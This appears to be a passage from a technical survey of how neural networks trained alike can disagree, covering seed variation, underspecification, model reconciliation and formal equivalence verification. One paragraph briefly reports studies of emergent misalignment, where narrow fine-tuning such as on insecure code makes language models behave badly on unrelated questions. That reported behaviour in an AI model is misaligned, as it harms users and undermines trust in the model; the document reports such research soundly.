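Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. The 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The researchers used a significance test rather than a chosen margin of accuracy, and found only two of the 1,000 networks significantly less accurate than the best in their group of 50. The result is less convincing for breast ultrasound, where accuracy varied by up to 16% within one architecture and there were evidently too few images to tell good networks from worse ones.

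Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets to separate the effects of different sources of randomness. They varied the starting weights, the order of the examples or the dropout (which units the training switched off at random), one at a time or all together. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually produced the fewest near-best networks but the most disagreement among them, so the number of near-best networks does not reliably indicate how much they disagree. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference.

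Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They used data on more than 17,500 releases to build 78 linear models, not neural networks, with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. They compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

| Task | Models | Cases on which some model dissents |
|---|---|---|
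| Blood cells (Lockfisch and colleagues) | 50 networks | 1.2% |
| Breast ultrasound (Lockfisch and colleagues) | 50 networks | 50% |
| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST (Apicella and colleagues) | up to 100 networks | usually under 20% |
| Objects, CIFAR-10 (Apicella and colleagues) | up to 100 networks | up to about 50% |
| Reoffending, Catalonia (Singh and Castillo) | 78 linear models | about 30% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS (Marx and colleagues) | all linear models within 1% | 44% |

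The medical figures are for the architectures with the least and the most disagreement.

The last column can make the models look less alike than they are, because it counts a case even if only one model in a hundred disagrees with the rest. In Catalonia, two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people. The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong on about 14% of pictures, so two typical networks could disagree on at most about 28%, even though up to half of the pictures had at least one network that disagreed with the rest.

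More accurate networks generally disagree less. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a network with nearly four times as many weights, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on two of five datasets, and the share of cases on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. Neither changed much on the other three datasets, so extra size seems to increase agreement only when it improves accuracy.

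### Same answer, different features

Models may also give the same answer for different reasons. Singh and Castillo's models weighted the same facts about a person very differently, yet mostly gave the same answer. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Apicella and colleagues compared networks that gave the same answer to the same input. They used four methods that rate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, and measured how much the two networks' top-rated parts overlapped. On tabular data, overlap was generally lowest between networks with different starting weights. On images, overlap depended less on what had varied in training.

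The ratings are evidence that the networks compute different functions, rather than the same function through different mechanisms. One of the methods uses gradients, which measure how quickly a network's score changes as each input value changes. If two networks gave the same scores to every input close to a given picture, their gradients at that picture would be identical. So where the gradients differ, the networks must score some slightly altered picture differently, and they compute different functions on any domain that includes it. Apicella and colleagues caution that the ratings do not reveal the networks' causal mechanisms.

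### Reconciling, averaging and abstaining

If two models disagree strongly over a whole group of cases, the outcomes can show that at least one is wrong there. Suppose one model gives a group of borrowers an average 70% chance of repaying and another gives them 40%. If 60% repay, the second model is further off. Raising its predictions for that group by 20 points improves it and narrows the disagreement.

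Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turned this idea, which others had proposed in 2023, into a practical procedure. It repeatedly finds the two models that disagree most and moves the worse one's predictions toward both the true outcomes and the average prediction of all the models, keeping each change only if the error falls. With 25 models of several kinds on each of four datasets, this cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to almost 100%, while accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. But error measured against similar cases fell by only 1% to 5%, because the procedure can't find a mistake that all the models share. A separate step that compared each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases corrected more of these mistakes but sometimes reduced accuracy.

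Averaging the models gives each case a single answer without making the models agree. An average of only a few models also depends partly on chance, since another three networks from the same training procedure may have a different average. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combined averaging with a system that sends a case to a person if the average score is close to the threshold or if small changes to the input move the scores too much. In a test on recognizing paraphrases, a single language model failed to flag about 40% of its errors. An average of three failed to flag about 25%, and an average of 100 about 15%. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models.

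Abstention, like reconciliation, misses errors that all the networks share. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 networks got wrong, and a system that checks for disagreement would not flag them.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns. This does not identify which model is right, but it follows the principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with their initial models, it reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

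### Noisy labels or different rules

Two networks that give different answers to the same input compute different functions, but the reason they differ is uncertain. The labels may have been too noisy or ambiguous for the networks to learn a single answer, or the networks may have learned different rules for inputs whose answer is clear. Label noise does not always cause disagreement. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, two networks that always gave the more likely answer would agree on every input, though each would appear to have 10% error.

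The disagreement rate cannot separate these causes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that disagreement among retrained networks reflects the training procedure rather than how much is unknown. This disagreement can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains, and in networks that fit their training data exactly, it can reflect only the random starting weights. Young also proved that more data from the training distribution cannot remove every kind of uncertainty.

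Better evidence would come from asking many people to label each test input. If they all agree, an ambiguous answer can't explain why the networks differ. The networks' differences are harder to interpret when people are split, because annotators often disagree for good reasons, for example about whether a message is polite (*Distributions In, Distributions Out*, 2025).

Researchers could also add a known amount of noise to the training labels. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) did this to check a measure of uncertainty, randomly replacing between 10% and 50% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and leaving the test pictures clean. Training pools of 100 networks this way would show how much disagreement each level of noise causes. If much of the disagreement on unanimously labeled pictures remained even with clean training labels and more examples, that would be strong evidence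 that the networks had learned different rules. Predictions about reoffending are harder to test this way, because the outcome of each release can be observed only once.

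## How far networks trained alike diverge on new kinds of input

Researchers can design test inputs whose right answers are obvious to people, which makes noisy labels a weaker explanation for disagreement. On some of these inputs, networks trained alike differ far more than they do on familiar ones.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. The bracket task is underspecified because its 200 training strings fit both the counting rule and the nesting rule.

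Networks can also fail on new inputs because the training data conflict with the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks reflected things the doctors knew that the pictures might not show, so any network with the best possible test score had to use them. Networks trained alike on such conflicting data should all fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When the task is merely underspecified, equally accurate networks fail differently because only some of them rely on a misleading cue.

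Underspecification can be corrected without lowering accuracy on the ordinary test, whereas correcting a conflict usually lowers it somewhat. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predicted kidney injury from hospital records and relied to varying degrees on the time of day. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day predicted injuries in the ordinary test data just as well.

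A simple model of an epidemic shows how data can leave a prediction open. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate:

dI/dt = (β · S/N − 1/D) · I

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, S is the number of people who can still catch it, N is the population and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. In all three cases below, infections at first grow by about 10% a day:

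| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Largest share infected at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the model's formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from. Some forecasts matched the data equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

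### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification in deep networks by retraining a network several times and changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They confirm that the networks do almost equally well on the ordinary test, then run stress tests for behavior that the ordinary test does not check. A stress test might compare accuracy across groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. The researchers then examine how much the stress-test results vary, whether ordinary accuracy predicts them, and whether they vary more than chance would explain.

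In one study, researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on damaged copies of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
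| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Changing the random seed had about twenty times as much effect on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, the networks were almost equally accurate, but pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is expected because networks that make more mistakes can disagree more often. A larger network, pretrained on far more pictures, disagreed with its retrained copies on 9% of the ordinary pictures and 25% of the ObjectNet pictures. Better training therefore reduced disagreement on both sets, but proportionally less on ObjectNet.

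In another case study, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT from five seeds. They then fine-tuned each version 20 separate times, training it further on the narrower task of working out what a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences whose wording settled whether "he" or "she" referred to someone with a given profession. The researchers measured how far the pronoun's gender shifted each network's answer. The correlation between these shifts and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the networks, and had almost no relation to accuracy. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained version tended to have similar correlations, so some of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

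The evidence is weaker in some other cases. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy on patients of the same skin type, but for most skin types the variation was no larger than chance could produce. But changing only the seed yields a small part of the range of networks that a training procedure could return. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate, would reveal much more variation.

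### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 networks started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

On the standard test, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences that would mislead a network relying on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Although the grammar is simple, accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The best and worst networks must therefore have disagreed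 on at least 66% of these pairs.

The networks diverged this much on only some kinds of unfamiliar sentence. McCoy and colleagues grouped their sentences into six categories, and accuracy was fairly stable across networks in five. Most networks failed in the same way on some constructions. For instance, none scored above 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which they wrongly classified as implying that the senators helped the managers. The large differences arose mainly where a network could either use word order or ignore it.

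There is also evidence that these networks learned distinct strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the networks that used word order and those that ignored it lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of weight settings with low loss. Moving from one basin to another means passing through settings with higher loss.

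A network can do well by luck on a particular set of test examples. Such luck cannot plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it may explain small differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained networks.

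### Speech recognition in 2026

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a similar contrast in a much larger system. They adapted a speech recognizer built on a language model with 2 billion weights, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings and repeating the training with six random seeds. On other audiobook recordings, the networks' word error rates, roughly the percentage of words they got wrong, differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The network with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

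Some of this contrast is due to the difficulty of the recordings. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on clear audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. The increase from 4.7% to 18.6% suggests that the change of source mattered more than difficulty alone.

All six networks started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only dropout and the order of the recordings. Most of the variation remained with dropout turned off. Ginjala and colleagues think the order of the recordings probably matters most, but they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware did the calculations.

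Across three seeds, a version with 8 billion weights differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. It is unclear whether its size made it more stable, because three runs usually cover a narrower range than six. Adapting the smaller model on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's effect on gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers, but did not eliminate it. Repeating the original 460 hours three times did not reduce the effect.

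The random seed used in training can also affect how a network responds to tiny changes in familiar inputs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits with about 99.5% accuracy. For each of 100 pictures, they tried to prove that no change of up to 0.007 in any pixel would alter the network's answer. They succeeded for 54% of pictures on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 29 percentage points. However, a proof can fail even when no such change would alter the answer, so some networks may have been just as stable as others but harder to analyze within the five-minute limit.

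### Large language models from several seeds

Several studies of language models find close agreement between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and concluded that language modeling is largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds averaged 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% on a set of standard tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) used three seeds to fine-tune a 14-billion-weight model on mathematical reasoning. By the end of training, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.6 points on each of eight benchmarks, including ones for following instructions and avoiding false statements, which were not part of the training task.

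As with the ObjectNet networks, however, similar average scores do not show that the models give the same answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the probabilities that different training runs assigned to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The runs became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and then slowly became more alike again. Larger models recovered their earlier agreement faster, and the smaller ones never fully recovered it. The runs agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. These results suggest that networks agree more when they are larger and when their training data contain more examples of the kind of input being tested.

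Other studies find substantial differences. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in benchmark accuracy, even when trained on the data in the same order. Their ability to predict text was relatively stable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds for cognitive biases. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another.

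In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. A typical statement gave the distance between two cities, and the models never received coordinates. Their final losses were all within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. During fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two regions.

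The median model answered 89% of new questions of the familiar kind correctly. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss did not help find those 15. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 new seeds each, the pretraining seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. A developer who compares several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model could therefore miss most of the variation.

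They also taught facts about invented people, cities and countries to Pythia, a family of public language models. They used two model sizes, with ten versions of each, pretrained from different random seeds. The test questions required combining two facts the model had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the versions with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. Divergence did not shrink with size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are very small by current standards.

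Evidence from larger models is mixed. Some of it comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights and found the effect consistently across seeds in only two. Seeds may not have disagreed in all of the other ten, because a model that never shows the effect is also consistent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions to one such task. They found no strong run that fitted the task as well but behaved better in general, which is some evidence that training on that task leads to one outcome.

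### Training networks to differ

Retrained networks may agree on new kinds of input because the data allow only one good solution, or because the training procedure keeps arriving at the same one among many. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by searching for networks that fit the same data but behave differently on other inputs.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the earlier layers. Suppose every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The method also needs new pictures without labels, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. Training then minimizes:

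loss = errors of all heads on the labeled pictures + λ · mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabeled pictures

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and λ sets how much this counts. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that recognizes animals and a head that recognizes backgrounds have a mutual information of 0. Two heads that always agree have 1 bit, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers, so reversing one head's answers doesn't lower the mutual information. A further term penalizes a head that gives nearly every picture the same answer. Finally, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that gets the most right.

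Lee and colleagues trained networks on pictures of birds in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. Training two networks independently and using labels to choose the better one gave 36.0%, while using two heads trained to differ gave 82.4%. The independently trained networks evidently shared much the same weakness, although the data also allowed a far better solution.

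Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare networks by how sensitive their scores are to each pixel, as measured by gradients. For every training picture and every pair of networks, they add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = cos²(angle between the two gradients)

The penalty is 0 when the gradients are at right angles. A slight change to the picture in the direction that most affects one network's score then has almost no effect on the other's. But networks could satisfy this condition by reacting differently to isolated pixels and still agree on every natural picture. Teney and colleagues therefore add another penalty that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which real pictures vary. They estimate these directions from unlabeled examples.

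The method was tested on collages of four small pictures. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. In each test, only one was informative, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse networks | Trained on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | about 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
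| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Car or truck | about 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit, the easiest cue. The diverse networks together learned all four cues, after some further training on the parts of the collages that each network used most.

They found a similar pattern in the tumor slides of Camelyon17. When they kept a trained network's earlier layers fixed and retrained only its final classifier, accuracy at the new hospital stayed at about 68% across random seeds. With the two penalties, accuracy varied widely, and the best of 12 classifiers averaged 82%. The stability across seeds came from the training procedure's bias, since the data and the fixed layers allowed very different classifiers.

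These methods show what solutions can fit the training data, but not which ones ordinary training is likely to produce. A developer who always uses the same training procedure may never encounter most of these solutions. The methods do show that agreement between networks trained from different seeds is poor evidence that a network has learned the intended rule. Both methods also need outside information, usually labels for some of the new inputs, to choose among the solutions they find.

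### Measuring divergence at present scale

Nobody yet knows how common large divergence is among today's largest language models. Pretraining is expensive, so most experiments with many separate pretraining runs use small models, while experiments with large models usually vary only the fine-tuning. Yang and Park say they do not know whether their result holds at larger scale.

A convincing study would pretrain perhaps ten models at each of several sizes, up to the largest affordable, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. Ten models give 45 pairs to compare at each size. The researchers would choose a wide range of stress tests before seeing any results, since picking a few tests afterwards for their large differences would exaggerate how common divergence is. They would use questions whose answers people agree on, and record individual answers as well as average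 scores. Because language models usually choose words partly at random, the researchers would also need to measure how often one model gives different answers to the same question.

If disagreement between models on the stress tests fell towards that baseline as the models got larger, that would be good evidence that scale leads networks to the same function over a wide domain. If disagreement stayed high while the models' ordinary scores converged, underspecification would remain a serious problem at present scale. Repeating the study with different learning rates and data orders would show whether any agreement depended on one training recipe.

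## How agreement over a whole domain can be proved or estimated

A claim that two networks agree on a domain usually covers inputs that nobody has run. If the domain is small, one can run both networks on every input. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 input pairs, and a computer can compare two small networks on all of them almost instantly. For larger domains, one can test a random sample to estimate how often the networks disagree, or try to prove that they never do.

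### What a clean sample implies

Suppose two networks give the same answer on each of n independent random inputs. If their true disagreement rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the probability is just under 5%, and it is lower for larger p. Agreement on all 3,000 inputs therefore gives 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, because ln 20 is close to 3. One disagreement among the 3,000 inputs raises the limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

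The test uses only the two networks' outputs, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it works for networks of any size. But the inputs must be independent, unlike 3,000 consecutive frames of one video. Using the sample to choose a network also weakens the result. If developers compress a network in 20 ways and keep a version that matches the original on every sampled input, the upper limit on the disagreement rate roughly doubles to 0.2%, because any of the 20 could have matched by luck.

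### Carrying the limit over to other inputs

The limit of 0.1% applies to the distribution that supplied the sample. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under that distribution and Q(x) its probability under a new one. If no input is more than r times as likely under Q as under P, then, summing over the inputs on which the networks disagree:

new disagreement rate = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ r · P(x) = r · old disagreement rate

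With r = 50, a limit of 0.1% becomes 5%, and the true rate can be that high. Suppose 1% of the old pictures and 50% of the new ones show streets at night, with no other change in the mix. If the networks disagree only on night pictures, and on 0.1% of the old pictures overall, then they disagree on one night picture in ten, and so on 5% of the new pictures.

If Q includes inputs that P never yields, no finite r exists. The networks could disagree on every one of those inputs, however large the sample from P on which they agreed. If those inputs make up a share s of Q and r holds for the rest, the upper limit on disagreement under Q is s + r · 0.1%. With s = 20% and r = 50, the limit is 25%.

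| New distribution | Limit after 3,000 clean inputs | Clean inputs needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old one | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| r = 50 | 5% | 150,000 |
| r = 1,024 | none below 100% | about 3 million |
| Only inputs the old one never yields | none | no number is enough |

Values of r above 1,000 are easy to reach. If inputs have ten independent features and the new distribution doubles the probability of one value of each feature, an input with all ten of those values becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. In text, where every word is a feature, r can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

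The bracket task is an example of the table's last row, because its training data contains none of the 56 strings on which counting and nesting disagree. Even when r is finite, the calculation has limited practical use, because anyone who knows r can usually sample the new inputs and test the networks on them directly.

### Searching for a counterexample

A proof covers every input in a stated region, including those a sample would miss. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, verification programs usually search for a counterexample. To compare two ReLU networks, the program writes each network as a set of equations with the same input x and adds the negation of the claim, such as "some score differs by at least ε". Any solution to these constraints gives an input on which the networks disagree. If the program proves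 that no solution exists, the networks are equivalent within ε on the region.

Take the two-unit network from earlier and a compressed version with one slightly different weight:

y = 4 · max(0, x + 1) + 2 · max(0, 3 − x)

y′ = 4.1 · max(0, x + 1) + 2 · max(0, 3 − x)

Let x range from −2 to 5. The ReLUs switch on or off at x = −1 and x = 3, which divides the range into three intervals. Each network's graph is a straight line on each interval, so the largest difference between the networks must be at an endpoint of an interval. It is 0.6, at x = 5, so the networks are equivalent within 1 but not within 0.5. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a general version of this method, which keeps dividing the region until it reaches a proof or a counterexample.

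The difficulty is the number of pieces. N ReLUs have up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025), so a pair of networks with 300 ReLUs each could have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Most verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They calculate rough limits on the output for a whole region. Only where those limits are too loose do they split the region or consider a ReLU's on and off cases separately, and they discard any branch that cannot contain a counterexample.

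### Tracking the difference between two networks

Limits on the difference between two networks' outputs can be very loose if a program calculates each network's range separately. In the example, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 6 and the second's between 0 and 5. Simple interval arithmetic then puts y between 0 and 34 and y′ between 0 and 34.6. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 34.6, even though the real maximum is 0.6.

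Differential verification instead follows the difference through the layers. For weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂:

difference after the weights = W₁ · (difference before) + (W₁ − W₂) · (second network's activations) + (b₁ − b₂)

A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, because max(0, a) − max(0, b) lies between 0 and a − b. In the example, the hidden units are identical, so the only difference comes from the changed weight, and the limit is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a simpler case, two copies of one network, where tracking the difference proves that it is 0 but subtracting separate limits on the two outputs does not.

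The method depends on corresponding units having similar weights. If the second network is the original with its two units swapped, the true difference is 0, but tracking the difference unit by unit, again with simple intervals, gives an upper bound of 44. A program could undo a simple swap first, but networks trained from different random starts generally have no such exact match between their units. The method therefore helps least with many of the pairs that people describe as having the same function but different mechanisms.

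### Why no known method is fast on every pair

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent within a tolerance is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Asking whether the networks differ by at least ε on some input is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running both networks on it. This problem is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and no fast method is known. The networks are equivalent when the answer is "no", so deciding equivalence is coNP-complete.

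The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete: given one network N and some linear constraints on its input and output, does any input satisfy them all? From N, one builds a second network that computes N(x) + d(x). The extra part d is made of ReLUs and has this property:

d(x) ≥ ε exactly when x satisfies every constraint

To construct d, let v be the largest amount by which x violates any constraint, with v negative if x satisfies them all strictly. Then d = max(0, 2ε − max(0, v + ε)). If x only just satisfies the constraints, v is 0 and d is ε. If x violates one by ε or more, d is 0. The two networks therefore differ by at least ε somewhere if and only if the original problem has a solution, so a fast equivalence checker would also solve that problem.

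The hard pairs in this proof resemble the adder and the quus network. One network is a copy of the other with an exception added, and checking equivalence means determining whether any input triggers the exception. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real pairs are much easier to check. Teuber and colleagues later proved that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete.

### What current tools can handle

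VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues released in 2024, tracks differences and splits the input region in half when its bounds are too loose. They tested it mainly on networks paired with pruned copies, made by removing some units and, in some cases, training further. It ran on a single thread of a desktop processor, with a time limit of two minutes per problem for the first two rows below and ten minutes for the third.

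| Networks | Region | Claim to prove | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs, about 300 units | Set ranges of flight conditions | Scores within 0.05 | 150 of 306 |
| Handwritten digits, 784 inputs, 200 units | Every pixel varies by 3 to 6 gray levels, or 15 to 24 pixels vary freely | Scores within 1 | 352 of 701 |
| Particle collisions, 16 inputs, 40 to 160 units | Up to 3 standard deviations around the average input | Same top class when confident | 77 of 1,600 |

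Many of the unproved claims were false. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 153 of the collision-avoidance claims, leaving only three undecided, and to 1,427 of the claims about particle collisions, where pruning had badly damaged some of the networks. Tracking the difference helped greatly with the digits, since VeryDiff proved only 23 of the 701 claims without it. VeryDiff also handled digit networks with three layers of 1,024 units on a slightly weaker claim about a single score.

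The third row uses a form of equivalence that Teuber and colleagues designed for classifiers. Pruning nearly always moves the boundary between two classes a little, so top-1 equivalence tends to fail on any large region. They require the new network to choose the same class only where the original gives its top class a probability of at least δ. The original's top score then leads every other score by at least:

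ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 the lead is about 2.2, so the top class cannot change if every score moves by less than 1.1. In one case, VeryDiff proved this property at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds for a network with two layers of 20 units and its pruned and retrained copy. The confidence threshold allows proofs over much larger regions than small neighborhoods of single images, but the guarantee does not cover inputs on which the original network is unsure. To know whether an input is covered, a user also has to run the original network, which the new one was meant to replace.

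Equivalence can be proved at small scale for networks with different structures. In 2021, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues compared collision-avoidance networks with smaller ones trained to imitate them, and proved two pairs equivalent within 0.05 in 85 and 109 seconds. They had trained each pair in a way that made agreement likely on parts of the input space. An older differential tool quickly verified copies whose weights had only been rounded, but it was slower than the team's tool on retrained copies and ran out of time at tight tolerances.

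*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs in a region on which a network and its compressed copy stay within a tolerance of each other, rather than requiring this for every input. The largest networks tested had five layers of 2,048 units, or roughly 23 million weights, and classified small color pictures. Only 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary. With 5% of the network pruned, the method could guarantee agreement on 99.99% of inputs when those pixels changed by up to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a proof covering every input.

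Sampling is a good alternative to this kind of guarantee. About 207,000 random inputs from the same region, with no disagreements among them, would support the same 99.99% figure. If the true share were lower, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be less than one in a billion. A proof is most valuable when even one disagreement matters.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of comparing two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, rather than two networks on the same input. They split cases by whether the difference between the two runs at a unit is positive or negative, and solved more problems than with splits on individual units.

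These proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled way to account for rounding errors. Two networks proved exactly equal could therefore differ in the last decimal places on real hardware, although this matters less when the proof allows a tolerance much larger than the rounding error.

### The distance to large language models

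No existing tool comes close to proving that two large language models agree over a useful range of text. Models with hundreds of billions of weights are more than 10,000 times the size of the largest network in the SimCert tests, and only 30 pixels of that network's input were allowed to vary. Transformers also multiply activations together in their attention layers, so they are not made of flat pieces like ReLU networks. The domain is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens.

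The nearest results concern single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked mostly with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They compared parts of it with replacement networks, which are trained to imitate a layer or reconstruct its activations using features that people can interpret. For each test sentence, they replaced words with synonyms, built a region around the resulting activations, and calculated a limit on how much the original and the replacement could differ within that region.

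In an early layer, the typical limit was below 1 for every activation, about as large as the changes that the altered sentences caused in GPT-2. The gap was larger in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger gaps there, so the verifier's weakness was not the only cause. Retraining one replacement to take the verifier's limits into account reduced the proved limit by about 90%.

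Ladner and Althoff want to chain such proofs through the whole model, which requires each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the region already verified for the next. In one of their examples, the verified regions were still about five times too small. Research on much larger models deals with an easier problem than whether two separately trained models agree. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) is about checking that implementations of a model in different software frameworks do the same calculation.

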